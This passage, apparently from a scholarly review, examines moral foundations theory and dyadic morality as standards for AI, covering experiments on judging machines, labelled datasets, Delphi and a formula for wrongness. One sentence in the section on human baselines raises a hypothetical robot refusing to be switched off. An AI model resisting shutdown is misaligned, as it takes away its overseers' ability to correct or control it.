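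Even a clear result would be direct evidence about the model and only indirect evidence about people. A model learns from what people write, and people who write about morality usually give reasons. If Haidt is right that many of those reasons come after the judgement, a model could learn a strong link between harm and wrongness that plays a much smaller part in how people judge. The pluralist results have a similar weakness, because the questionnaires and the papers about them are on the internet, and a model may have been trained on text that groups loyalty, authority and purity together. Jung and colleagues reduced this problem for the MFQ by writing new versions of its items, but new wording can't remove the theory from a model's training data.

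## Experiments on how people judge machines

Kirgis compared how language models and Americans rated vignettes about human behaviour, such as one in which a boy turns up the television while his father talks about his military service. Even if a model matched the Americans' ratings exactly, we might still learn little about what people will accept from a machine.

### Old wrongs with new culprits

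In *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, Maninger and Shank (2022) rewrote 18 of these vignettes so that an artificial agent commits the violation. For example, a smart home system turns up the television while its user talks about his military service, a robotic mascot boos its own school's team, and a robot in a morgue leaves its spare battery on a dead body to charge. The vignettes cover the usual five foundations and liberty. Maninger and Shank call violations of liberty "oppression" and violations of authority "subversion".

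In the first study, 135 people recruited online judged the machines, and Maninger and Shank compared their answers with the older ratings of human culprits. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the culprit, because rewriting a vignette can change other details too. In the original morgue story, for example, an employee eats pizza off the corpse, which a machine can't do. For the second study, Maninger and Shank therefore turned the machine versions back into human ones, changing as little as possible besides the culprit, and randomly assigned 281 new participants to judge either people or machines.

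In the second study, participants rated the machines' acts almost as wrong as the people's. The averages were 3.41 and 3.56 on a five-point scale, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Participants disagreed more about what kind of wrong the acts were. The table gives the percentage who chose the foundation that each vignette was meant to violate.

| Foundation | Human culprit (%) | Machine culprit (%) |
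|---|---|---|
| Care | 69 | 65 |
| Fairness | 77 | 71 |
| Loyalty | 49 | 44 |
| Authority | 56 | 21 |
| Purity | 50 | 43 |
| Liberty | 53 | 34 |

Judgements of machines and people differed significantly, in the statistical sense, only for authority and liberty. For authority, 39 per cent of participants saw nothing wrong when a machine did the act, compared with 18 per cent when a person did. For liberty, about a third saw nothing wrong in each case, but participants assigned the machine's act to a foundation other than liberty more often than the person's.

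Maninger and Shank expected loyalty, authority and liberty to stand out, because these wrongs depend on social ties that machines don't usually have. They were right about two of the three. The result for authority also fits Rai and Fiske's account, since insubordination requires a subordinate, and most people probably think of a smart home system as an appliance. But authority and liberty had only two vignettes each. The researchers dropped a third authority vignette, about interrupting somebody's story, because participants saw no moral violation in it even when a person interrupted.

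Jaime Banks had earlier asked people to evaluate humans and robots whose answers to moral dilemmas upheld or violated each moral foundation. According to Maninger and Shank, she found that people's moral attributions did not depend much on whether a human or a robot had answered. This agrees with the small difference in wrongness that Maninger and Shank found, although giving a bad answer to a dilemma is a milder offence than acting on it.

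### Blame, and the exception for harm

The difference in blame was much larger. Participants' average blame rating was 2.34 out of 5 for machines and 3.88 for people, a gap of more than one standard deviation. They also thought the machines had less ability to change the outcome, and called 44 per cent of the machines' acts intentional, compared with 82 per cent of the people's. These judgements, together with those about reasons, responsibility and wrongness, accounted for most of the gap in blame.

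Maninger and Shank then asked whether these judgements affect blame in the same way for humans and machines. The more wrong participants thought an act was, the more they blamed whoever did it, but this link was generally weaker for machines. Harm (a violation of care) was the exception, with no significant difference between the two. Maninger and Shank take this as support for Schein and Gray's view that harm is the most fundamental moral violation, and suggest that a machine that directly hurts somebody receives a fuller share of the blame.

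This is a lot to conclude from a non-significant result. The analysis of harm used 279 ratings, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and some of the estimates were in the same direction as those for the other foundations. For example, an agent's perceived ability also seemed to affect blame less when a machine did the harm. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that, for the foundations in general, ability matters more with machines.) Participants did not blame machines and people equally for harm, but the analysis detected no difference in how their other judgements affected blame.

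Harm and authority were also the only two foundations for which participants in both studies rated the human's act as significantly more wrong than the machine's. This result would be odd if the culprit's identity mattered least for harm. The vignettes are a further reason for caution, because two of the three harms are rude remarks about a woman's weight and the third is jabbing a dog to make it do tricks.

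### Accidents and intentions

A British experiment clarifies the role of harm, and one of its stories closely resembles the household robot case. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) told 625 people about Alice, a cleaner who uses an old national flag on a family's bathroom floor and then throws it away. In other stories, Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian, or gives women lower pay rises. Some participants read that Alice was human, and the rest read one of four descriptions of Alice as a machine. All participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each act was.

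The researchers then estimated how ratings of harm (H) and intention (I) combine to predict wrongness (W), with all three on a scale from 0 to 1:

H: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

Putting in the extreme values shows what the equations imply.

| Act | Predicted wrongness, human | Predicted wrongness, machine |
|---|---|---|
| Very harmful, unintended | 0.37 | 0.53 |
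| Harmless, fully intended | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Very harmful, fully intended | 0.96 | 0.91 |

People judge accidents less harshly when a human causes them, and harmless misdeeds less harshly when a machine commits them. This may explain why Maninger and Shank's participants judged harmful acts by machines less severely than those by humans. Insulting a woman and jabbing a dog look deliberate when a person does them, and a machine avoids any condemnation that depends on intent.

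Dyadic morality requires an intentional agent, but people judged the machines most harshly relative to the human when they saw no intention. This is a problem for the theory, although the extra weight on harm seems to support it. Gray's group could answer that people complete the dyad by imagining a careless designer, which is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues didn't ask about designers. Harm and intention also explained about half of the variation in wrongness for the human Alice and only 27 per cent for the machines, though pooling four different machines may account for part of the difference. When the researchers adjusted for some participants being harsher judges than others, the extra weight on harm shrank, and it disappeared for fully intentional acts.

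The equations pool all nine stories, so they can't show whether people judge the flag by the same rule as the car accident.

### Whether a machine makes a ready culprit

Dyadic morality also predicts, more specifically, that people should readily blame machines. People credit machines with some ability to plan and act but almost none to feel, and moral typecasting implies that they readily blame beings of that kind.

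The low blame in Maninger and Shank's study counts against the simple form of this prediction. So does a finding they cite from Gray's own group, that discrimination by an algorithm offends people less than discrimination by a person because they hesitate to think of a machine as prejudiced. A defender of the prediction can reply that these machines didn't seem to be full agents. That is fair, since participants doubted both the machines' intentions and their ability to do otherwise, but the prediction then applies to few machines. Of the four AI systems that *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) highlights, people saw the most moral agency in a self-driving Tesla and the least in a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The prediction is therefore most likely to hold for the car, and a household robot that cleans the bathroom is probably closer to the Roomba.

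Zhang and colleagues came closest to a proper test of typecasting, because their four machines combined high or low agency with high or low experience. People judged a machine more as they judge a human, giving more weight to intention, when it was described as more capable of planning and self-control. Describing it as more capable of feeling made no such difference. Agency therefore matters, as the theory says, but the study found no sign that people condemn a machine more readily because it cannot suffer. However, the participants rated wrongness rather than blame, and typecasting is mainly about blame.

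Some evidence from a different kind of case does favour the prediction. Across thirteen studies of trolley-style dilemmas, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people blame a robot more than a human for failing to act. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, describe this as empathy that people extend to the human but not to the machine. People can easily imagine how terrible the choice would be for a person at the lever. On this reading, the robot gets more blame because people don't feel sorry for it, which is at least close to what typecasting implies.

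### Whether a machine should decide at all

People may object to a machine making a decision at all, before they judge what it decides. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this objection. In the first, about 240 participants from the United States and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them. Participants rated how permissible this was on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for the program. The difference is 1.6 standard deviations, twice the conventional threshold for a large effect in psychology.

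Later studies found the same aversion for decisions about parole, medicine and military action. Participants still preferred a human when they read that the machine's decision had turned out well, so the aversion doesn't come only from an expectation that machines will choose badly. This is awkward for a harm theorist, who has to say that even when the decision was good and nobody suffered from it, people are thinking of the risk, or of other cases in which the machine might fail. None of the moral foundations obviously explains the aversion either.

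Bigman and Gray explain the aversion to machines making moral decisions by proposing that people think such decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. Participants' perceptions of the machines' minds statistically accounted for part of the aversion, but raising a machine's perceived capacity to feel did not reduce it. Making the machine an adviser to a human did reduce it, and so did stressing the machine's expertise, provided that its advantage over humans was made very obvious. People may care less about whether a machine has feelings than about whether it is competent and supervised.

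These studies are also eight years old, and many participants will have had little experience of machines that discuss moral questions. The studies would be worth repeating now.

### The engineers behind the robot

Chen and Xie studied how reminding people that somebody programmed a machine affects their moral judgements. In August 2025 they gave 1,002 American adults a version of the trolley problem. A mine train with four miners aboard has lost its brakes and will crash, killing all four, unless somebody diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants judged one of four agents: a repairman, an advanced repair robot, the same robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers who programmed it. For the engineers, the question was what they should program the robot to do.

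| Agent judged | Diverting the train is permissible (%) | The agent should do it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| Robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9 | 65.3 |

Participants' judgements of the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. However, participants were 10.4 percentage points less likely to say that the robot should divert the train when they knew that engineers had programmed it, and 13.4 points less likely to say that the engineers should program it to do so. Both differences are statistically significant.

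This is the "alignment target problem" of the title. A designer could aim for what people expect of a human in the situation, what they expect of a machine, or what they expect of somebody programming a machine, and these may differ. But the evidence for the third standard is weaker than the name suggests, because neither drop in the "should" answers is significant when the comparison is with the repairman instead of the robot (4.8 points for the programmed robot and 7.8 for the engineers). The robot on its own happened to score highest, which makes the gaps measured against it look larger. A majority in every condition favoured diverting the train.

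Chen and Xie call this a shift towards deontology, away from counting lives, and offer two explanations. People may object that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, or they may object to giving a machine such a task at all. A language model sorted the participants' written comments by theme. For the programmed robot, 12.4 per cent mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6 per cent for the robot alone, which gives some support to the second explanation. For the engineers the figure was only 5.6 per cent, so the policy explanation seems better there.

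These results don't necessarily contradict Bigman and Gray's, even though most people were content for the robot to act. Chen and Xie's participants didn't choose who would be at the lever. Someone can think that a machine should never have been given the decision, but that once it has been, the machine should save four people.

### Observers' own values

Observers also differ in their judgements. Telkamp and Anderson (2022), in *The Implications of Diverse Human Moral Foundations for Assessing the Ethicality of Artificial Intelligence*, propose that people will consider an organisation's use of AI ethical to the extent that it fits their own moral foundations. They apply this to the decision to use AI, the handling of data and the decisions the system makes. Their proposal is theoretical, but *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* provides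 some relevant evidence. Participants read about an AI system that had detected possible prejudice in cases about LGBTQ+ rights or environmental protection. Their trust in the system and willingness to act on its verdict depended on their political and moral beliefs as well as their general attitude to AI. A harm theorist could explain this as well as a pluralist could, because liberals and conservatives disagree about how vulnerable the environment and minorities are.

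Chen and Xie asked participants directly how important each foundation is for judging people and for judging AI. In every condition, purity scored higher for AI, by 1.3 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. However, the item about people asks whether an act violates religious sanctity or social decency, whereas the item about AI says that nobody should use it to violate human dignity. Plenty of people who don't care about the first will care about the second, so the higher scores don't show that people want machines to be purer than themselves. The authority items differ even more, since the one about AI concerns rigorous testing.

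### Choosing the right human baseline

A model that rates human misdeeds as people do can predict or share their judgements of human conduct. To find out whether people would accept the model's own conduct, a researcher needs ratings of machines doing the same things. If the small difference in wrongness that Maninger and Shank found is typical, the two sets of ratings will be close for many acts, but they may not be for violations of authority. If the household robot refused to clean with the flag, an evaluator who relied on judgements of disobedient employees would probably overestimate how many people would mind. However, reactions to turning up a television are a poor guide to how people would react if a robot refused to be switched off.

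A single correction can't turn a human moral standard into one for machines. Chen and Xie cite studies in which people were more likely to want a robot to sacrifice one person as a means of saving others than to want a human to do so, which suggests that machines should give more weight to the number of lives saved. But they also cite Kneer and Viehoff's finding that, when resources are scarce, people are more likely to want an AI to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit than to want a human to do so.

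Answers also depend on whether people are asked what is permissible or what the agent should do. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 89 of the 333 people who called diverting the train impermissible also said that the agent should do it. A benchmark would count these 89 people as opposed to the act if it covered only permissibility, but in favour if it covered only what the machine should do.

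## Systems and design proposals built on each account

Researchers have used moral foundations theory mainly to label collections of text and train models to reproduce the labels. The harm account and the other pluralist theories have inspired formulas and arguments more often than working systems.

### Rules of thumb and their labels

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, set out to record everyday social norms in a form that a language model could learn. They took about 104,000 one-line situations from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. For each situation, crowd workers wrote one to five "rules of thumb", which combine an action with a judgement of it, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The roughly 292,000 rules can conflict. When somebody punches a friend who stole from them, one rule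 is that injuring people is unacceptable and another is that it is OK to want revenge.

Workers also described the rules by 12 attributes, such as how many people would probably agree, whether the action is legal, and which of the five moral foundations the rule involves. Each foundation label applies to a rule, so one situation can have several labels. In the example, the rule against injury would presumably be labelled care, and a rule against betraying a friend would be labelled loyalty. This is a sensible way to record reasons, but it doesn't show whether a worker condemned the punch for those reasons or thought of them afterwards.

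Forbes and colleagues then trained several language models to write rules for new situations. In one test, they told the models which foundations and other attributes a rule should have, and people judged whether it had them. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong labels. For foundations, the best model scored 0.81, but a rule picked at random from the training data scored 0.75. The models had evidently learned little about how to write a rule for a particular foundation.

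Forbes and colleagues also had a model write rules for 50,000 political headlines. The rules for headlines from left-leaning sources more often concerned care and fairness, and those for headlines from right-leaning sources more often concerned loyalty and purity. They say this strongly corroborates the pattern psychologists had found with questionnaires. The directions match, except that authority showed no significant difference. However, the largest of these correlations is only 0.05, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation.

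In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to chatbots. They put questions from a Reddit forum to BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo, and collected labels for about 38,000 pairs of question and reply. Three annotators labelled each pair. Each wrote a rule of thumb, then said whether the reply agreed with it, how many people worldwide would accept it, how serious it would be to break it, and which foundations it involved. They could choose several foundations, or none, from a list of six that included liberty.

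In one example, a chatbot says it smokes marijuana to relax. A rule against using harmful substances falls under care, a rule that trying recreational drugs is OK under liberty, and a rule against breaking the law under authority. A fourth rule, that people should be able to use any treatment that works, falls under both care and liberty.

Ziems and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the labels from the rules alone. The table compares the better classifier with people who labelled the same kind of rules.

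| Foundation | Classifier (F1) | People (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Liberty | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Authority | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Purity | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Ziems and colleagues take the classifier's success as a sign that the labels are consistent and useful. The human scores are more worrying, because annotators often disagreed about which foundations a short rule involved, even though they had all passed a qualifying test that covered the foundations. A classifier can outscore them by learning the habits of the whole group, much as somebody who has seen many marked essays may predict the usual mark better than any one examiner does. Its success shows that it imitates the annotators well, but doesn't show that the categories are clear.

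The researchers had also selected the conversations partly by searching for words from a moral foundations dictionary, so the corpus can't show how much of morality the foundations leave out. A quarter of the annotators leaned conservative. Ziems and colleagues at least recorded their annotators' politics, whereas the public version of Social Chemistry 101 has no information about its annotators. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers therefore had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' gender, age and income.

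### What Delphi picked up

The Allen Institute for AI released a more ambitious system, Delphi, in October 2021. It gave a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million judgements from five collections, including Social Chemistry 101, and deliberately gave it no general principles. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tried to find out which principles it had learned anyway.

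The researchers gave Delphi the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but had to change the format because Delphi could answer only "good", "bad" or something neutral. For each question about relevance, they wrote ten prompts and counted how often Delphi treated the consideration as relevant or gave the expected verdict. The questionnaire's statements were harder to adapt because Delphi agreed with all of them, so the researchers also gave it milder opposing statements and awarded points when it rejected them.

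Delphi scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. On a second questionnaire, based on Shweder's three ethics, it scored higher on autonomy than on divinity and community. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to reflect the views of the people who labelled its training data, who were probably younger and more liberal than Americans in general. This is plausible, although nobody had recorded those workers' politics. The low loyalty score may instead be partly due to how the statements were adapted. For example, Delphi earned a point for rejecting the statement that one can sometimes be ashamed of one's country's history, which many patriots would accept.

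A third questionnaire measured utilitarian views. Delphi agreed with every item in favour of counting everybody's welfare equally, and with none in favour of harming somebody for a greater good. Its developers had reported that it judged running over one person to save four better than running over four to save one. Fraser and colleagues point out that this doesn't make it a utilitarian, because a deontologist would condemn both acts but also think the second worse.

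### Whether developers train models on the foundations

In *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Kush Varshney of IBM Research writes that moral foundations theory "is now widely used to train large language models" to be pro-social. He cites *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), which doesn't support the claim because the study tested finished models and didn't train any on the foundations.

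The last experiment in "Moral Foundations of Large Language Models" comes closest to a design. It used prompts chosen to make one version of GPT-3 put as much weight as possible on a single moral foundation, then asked the model to donate to the charity Save the Children. The model gave 39 per cent less when the prompt emphasised harm than when it emphasised loyalty, although a developer might expect a prompt about preventing harm to make it more generous. The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight, because the experiment had 20 runs per prompt and a menu of five amounts, but the result is a warning that emphasising a value in a prompt may not make a model act on it.

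*Scopes of Alignment*, an earlier paper by Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), similarly says that moral foundations theory "undergirds prevailing views of alignment", but the work it describes there analyses finished models. The rule-writing models and classifiers were trained on foundation labels. Ziems and colleagues also planned to use their corpus to penalise immoral replies during reinforcement learning, but left this for future work. None of this shows that training on foundation labels is widespread among developers of general-purpose models.

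### Five agents and one answer

*Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) proposes tuning a separate model to each value and combining their answers according to the context. Training a single model on several values at once can hide the conflicts between them.

*Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) describes a similar system in detail. Five fine-tuned "moral agents" each answer a question, and a language model splits their answers into short "moral units". The system pools these units and forms every possible pair. If each answer has four units, for example, there are 20 units and 190 pairs. A classifier then scores the pairs for each of five moral values, which gives five rankings of the pairs. The system fuses these rankings and repeats the step for up to six layers, as long as the rankings still differ enough.

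The procedure measures success by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a text with that of a reference answer. A high score shows that the fused answer resembles the reference, so the score's significance depends on who wrote the reference and how they balanced the values. Suppose a care robot receives advice from one agent to respect a patient's wish for privacy and from another to call the doctor. Fusion could easily produce a fluent paragraph that mentions both concerns, which would be fine as advice but would not settle whether the robot should call.

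### Detectors that cover several theories

A classifier can use more than one moral theory. For *MoVa* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues assembled 16 datasets covering four frameworks: moral foundations, morality as cooperation, Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, and Bernard Gert's "common morality", ten rules meant to prevent harm. They then looked for the best way to prompt a general-purpose language model to apply the labels.

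The best simple method was to ask the model about all of a framework's categories at once. On Reddit comments, asking about the foundations together rather than separately raised the F1 score from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. Giving the model definitions of the foundations, or asking it to explain its reasoning, did not significantly improve the scores further. When Chen and colleagues asked about one foundation and supplied the model's predictions for the other four, they recovered most of the improvement.

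Knowing whether a comment concerns care helps predict whether it also concerns authority. This would be surprising if people applied each label independently. However, like the factors in questionnaires, this pattern is weak evidence about mechanisms.

In some cases where the model and the human labels disagree, the model's label is also the better one. For example, the Moral Integrity Corpus includes the rule that people should be free to choose their preferred relationships, which the model labels as liberty but the human annotation does not.

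In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) built the theory of morality as cooperation into a detector of moral foundations. Their system, CHARM, adapts the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and gives it seven extra scores for each text, one for each of Curry's kinds of cooperation. When they removed these scores, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on a set of debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on vignettes written by psychologists.

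These drops are substantial and suggest that the two theories pick out much of the same language. They don't show that either theory describes how people judge. Chen and colleagues' prompting method, which uses no cooperation scores, did better than CHARM on the same vignettes (0.96 against 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). The extra theory may therefore be most useful to a small model that has seen few examples.

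### Harmlessness without the dyad

Varshney and colleagues note in *Scopes of Alignment* that the developers of leading models usually aim to make them helpful, harmless and honest. To train for harmlessness, they use reinforcement learning in which people or another model pick the least harmful of several answers. Some tests of agents also count harm. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from text adventure games, labels the harmful actions an agent takes while pursuing a game's goals.

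Such methods do not by themselves apply dyadic morality. A utilitarian could use them because suffering is bad, a deontologist because there is a duty not to injure people, and a foundation theorist because care is one of the foundations. A developer may also call an answer harmful because it breaks the law or embarrasses the company. To apply dyadic morality, a system would have to estimate how people perceive the agent, the patient and the damage, and then use these estimates to predict or guide a verdict.

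In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester argue that a machine should not value outcomes alone. Suppose a household robot can clean the bathroom floor with a mop or an old flag. The floor ends up equally clean, so a utility function based only on the state of the floor would rate the two acts equally. They propose a function Uₓ(s, a, s′), the value that an observer x gives to moving from state s to state s′ by action a. This lets the observer's view of the agent, the act and the patient affect the result.

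To combine observers, the system has each person divide a total weight of one among measurable features of the situation, then adds everyone's scores together. The features can include legal and cultural facts as well as facts about harm, so the function isn't tied to dyadic morality. For example, someone who cares about the flag for its own sake could give it most of their weight. Aliman and Kester didn't test the proposal.

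### From a dyad to an equation

Varshney's algebra, from May 2026, is the most explicit attempt to make dyadic morality computable. He wants a language model to read a description of a situation, identify the agent and the patient, and estimate three quantities: the agent's perceived intentionality (A), the patient's perceived vulnerability (P), and the harm that connects them (H). The paper first defines H by the magnitude of the harm and later by its perceived causality. P and H combine to give suffering, which combines with A to give wrongness (W). If the patient can't feel anything, P is zero and so is W, which is why people don't think it immoral to damage a rock.

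Several further steps adjust these quantities before the system calculates W. The completion operator supplies whatever is missing from the dyad:

C(O) → {A, P}

Here O is everything the observer knows about the case. If someone cleans with a flag in private, for example, the operator might add the nation as a patient. The notation shows that people add a missing patient, but not which patient they choose or how vulnerable it seems, and the size of W depends on both.

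Next, bad results make an act look more intentional. Varshney's example is a chief executive who starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment. If the programme harms the environment, people say he did it on purpose, but if it helps, they don't. The algebra represents this with an unspecified function that raises A when there is suffering. The observer then asks whether the harm would have happened without the agent's intention. If so, they see the event as a tragedy and look elsewhere for an agent.

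The typecasting operator turns moral typecasting into an inverse relation:

A ∝ 1/P

The constraint works only if A and P describe the same being. In the rest of the algebra, A belongs to the agent and P to the patient, who are usually different people. If a programmer applied the constraint literally, A × P would be constant, and neither intention nor vulnerability would affect the score. The constraint therefore needs separate values of A and P for each being. Even then it can't be exactly right, because a being with no vulnerability would have infinite agency.

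The final equation is:

W = k(A × P × H)^α

The exponent α represents how readily a community becomes outraged, and k represents how outrageous people find this kind of act. The paper mentions sacred taboos as a case where k is greater than 1.

### Attempted murder and negligent killing

Let k and α both be 1. In one invented case, someone attempts murder but causes only a slight injury. In another, someone kills a person through carelessness.

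| Case | A | P | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted murder | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.072 |
| Negligent killing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.144 |

Varshney's formula rates the careless person as twice as bad as the would-be murderer. Most people would surely rank them the other way round, and Varshney himself writes that people judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing. The formula gives that ranking when the killing is a pure accident, because A is then zero. But it also gives zero to someone who shoots at a sleeping man and misses, if the man never finds out.

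Changing α doesn't help, because raising both products to the same positive power leaves their order unchanged. The step that infers intention from suffering makes the problem worse, because if the death leads observers to raise A from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second case, W rises to 0.288. One remedy is to let H stand for the harm the agent was trying to cause, which gives the attempted murder an H of 0.9 and a score of 0.648. But H then describes the agent's plan rather than anything that happened to the patient, which fits neither of the paper's definitions.

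Another remedy would be to add the terms as well as multiplying them. The equation that Zhang and colleagues fitted to British judgements of a human agent gives intention some weight of its own. With the same values for intention and harm, it predicts a wrongness of 0.54 for the attempted murder and 0.46 for the negligent killing. Their equation for machines gives 0.44 and 0.57, which reverses the order. Neither equation comes from stories about murder, so these figures only suggest that a product of intention and harm is a poor model of how people judge one another, and that its ranking may happen to suit judgements of machines better.

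The paper contains no empirical test that could settle the matter. Varshney says he is presenting an existing theory in mathematical form, without offering evidence for it or defending it against its rivals. That is a legitimate aim, but multiplying A, P and H is a further assumption that general evidence for dyadic morality doesn't automatically support. People could condemn acts more when they see more intention, vulnerability and damage without multiplying the three.

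### A multiplier for taboos

Suppose an observer judges that the owner who cleans with the flag acts with strong intention (0.9), but that the nation is only slightly vulnerable (0.1) and suffers hardly any damage (0.1). With k at 1, W is 0.009. If the observer regards the flag as sacred, a designer can set k to 16, which makes W for cleaning with the flag equal to W for the negligent killing.

Two acts can therefore have the same agent, patient and harm but differ in wrongness because one breaks a taboo. Taboo-breaking looks very much like a concern other than harm. A foundation theorist could write the same equation with a different k for each foundation and describe it as a theory of how loyalty and purity make people condemn acts that do little harm.

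The equation is a compromise between the two sides, because it requires harm to be present but makes its weight depend on taboo. Varshney could reply that dyadic morality has always included broken norms and bad feelings, which k represents, and that harm remains necessary because no value of k can make W positive without a victim. Both points are correct, but they defend a weaker theory than the one in the paper's introduction, on which people differ only in how they perceive agents, patients and causes.

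It would also be hard to refute if researchers could choose k separately for every story, so they would need to fix k on one set of acts and then predict people's judgements of another. If setting k to 1 throughout predicted those judgements just as well, that would be good evidence for the harm account.

### What a designer could do with the score

Varshney proposes that a system settle conflicts between obligations by calculating W for each and dealing with the worse one first. Suppose a care robot's patient has asked it not to call the doctor. Observers might rate calling at A = 0.9, P = 0.5 and H = 0.2, where H reflects the loss of privacy, and staying silent at A = 0.4, P = 0.9 and H = 0.7. W is then 0.09 for calling and 0.252 for staying silent, so the robot should call. In a community that takes privacy more seriously and rates H for calling at 0.6, W for calling rises to 0.27 and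 the robot should stay silent. Varshney would welcome this sensitivity, since he wants language models to estimate the quantities from the viewpoint of a particular community, but the patient may not want the decision to depend on the community's view.

Other parts of the algebra describe habits of human judgement that a designer might not want to copy. When one person harms many, the "node collapse" operator merges the victims into a single patient and divides the group's perceived vulnerability by the number of victims. If a polluter poisons a river used by 1,000 people and the group's vulnerability is 0.8, each person's is 0.0008. This is meant to explain why people feel less outrage as the number of victims grows, a failing that a machine reasoning in the same way would share.

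Varshney also recommends that developers be open about a system's limits and explain its failures by its constraints, so that observers see less intention in it. Honest explanations are welcome, but a company could follow this advice and receive less blame without preventing any damage, because the recommendation changes A, the observer's perception, but not H.

His policy proposals start from the premise that people see AI as "the ultimate villain" because it seems able to act but not to suffer. But Maninger and Shank's participants blamed machines much less than they blamed people. He doesn't need this premise to suggest that a named human should be accountable or that a refusal should identify whom it protects.

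### Proposals from the other pluralist accounts

Dubljević has proposed the agent-deed-consequence model as a basis for decisions by autonomous vehicles. A car could treat crossing a solid line as a bad deed and avoiding a cyclist as a good consequence, but it is less obvious whether it should assess the character of the passenger, another driver or the company that made the car. Setting the weights is harder. In the experiment about the man and the needle, the deed counted for far more than the outcome, and a car with those weights would stay in its lane and hit the cyclist. The weights also change from case to case, so a designer would need a rule for adjusting them.

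Brian Earp and colleagues (2025) apply relational norms to AI, proposing that what a system should do for somebody depends on the role it fills, such as tutor or assistant. This approach suits a machine better than a universal list of values, because designers usually know what a product is for. But a care robot may be an assistant to the patient, a source of information for the relatives and a subordinate of the clinic in the same afternoon. Rai and Fiske doubt that there is a neutral way to choose between relationships, so the designer would have to choose, and should probably say so.

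Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems apply resource-rational contractualism, using rules in small matters and simulated negotiation in larger ones. The proposal includes a way to settle conflicts, which most pluralist accounts lack. The system must also estimate what each party stands to gain, and small errors can change the answer. In the flatmates example, the plan that gave each of them 4 won because its product was 16, against 9 for the unequal plan. If the system mistakes one of the 4s for a 2, the product falls to 8 and the unequal plan wins.

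A designer who can't decide between moral theories might let a machine weigh several of them. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that the weights should depend on the circumstances. A theory that judges acts by their consequences, for instance, deserves less trust when nobody can predict the consequences. They show formally that such a system can violate the weak Pareto principle, under which the combined judgement should prefer one act to another whenever every theory does.

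In an invented example, a care robot must choose between calling the doctor and waiting, using both a theory about consequences and a theory about duties.

| | Consequences | Duties | Weight on consequences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Wait | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

Calling scores higher than waiting under both theories. But the effects of calling are hard to predict, so the robot assesses it mostly by the theory of duties, which gives every option a low score. Waiting therefore gets the higher overall score. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data, and they conclude that the fault lies with methods that ignore context. They may be right that context should affect the weights. But a patient whose robot waited would have good reason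 to ask why it chose the option that scored lower under both theories.

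## Whether facts about moral judgement can set a standard for machines

A designer who can't decide how much weight a care robot should give to each moral concern might hope that psychology will settle the question. Two short arguments express this hope. One starts from moral foundations theory:

1. People judge right and wrong by five foundations.
2. Therefore machines should respect all five.

The other starts from dyadic morality:

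1. People judge an act wrong to the degree that they see it as harmful.
2. Therefore machines need only prevent harm.

Even if psychologists proved the opening line of either argument, its conclusion wouldn't follow.

### The missing premise

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, put a version of this rule in symbols:

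(Nc ∧ Gc) → Np

Nc means that the conclusion is normative, Gc that the premises alone ground it, and Np that at least one premise is normative. The grounding condition excludes inferences such as the one from "few people tell the truth" to "either not everybody tells the truth or deception is ethical". This inference is valid only because the premise guarantees that not everybody tells the truth, and the premise gives no support to the claim that deception is ethical.

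Both arguments about machines break the rule, and each needs a premise about what machines ought to do. The pluralist argument could become:

1. People judge right and wrong by five foundations.
2. Machines should give weight to every consideration by which people judge.
3. Therefore machines should give weight to all five.

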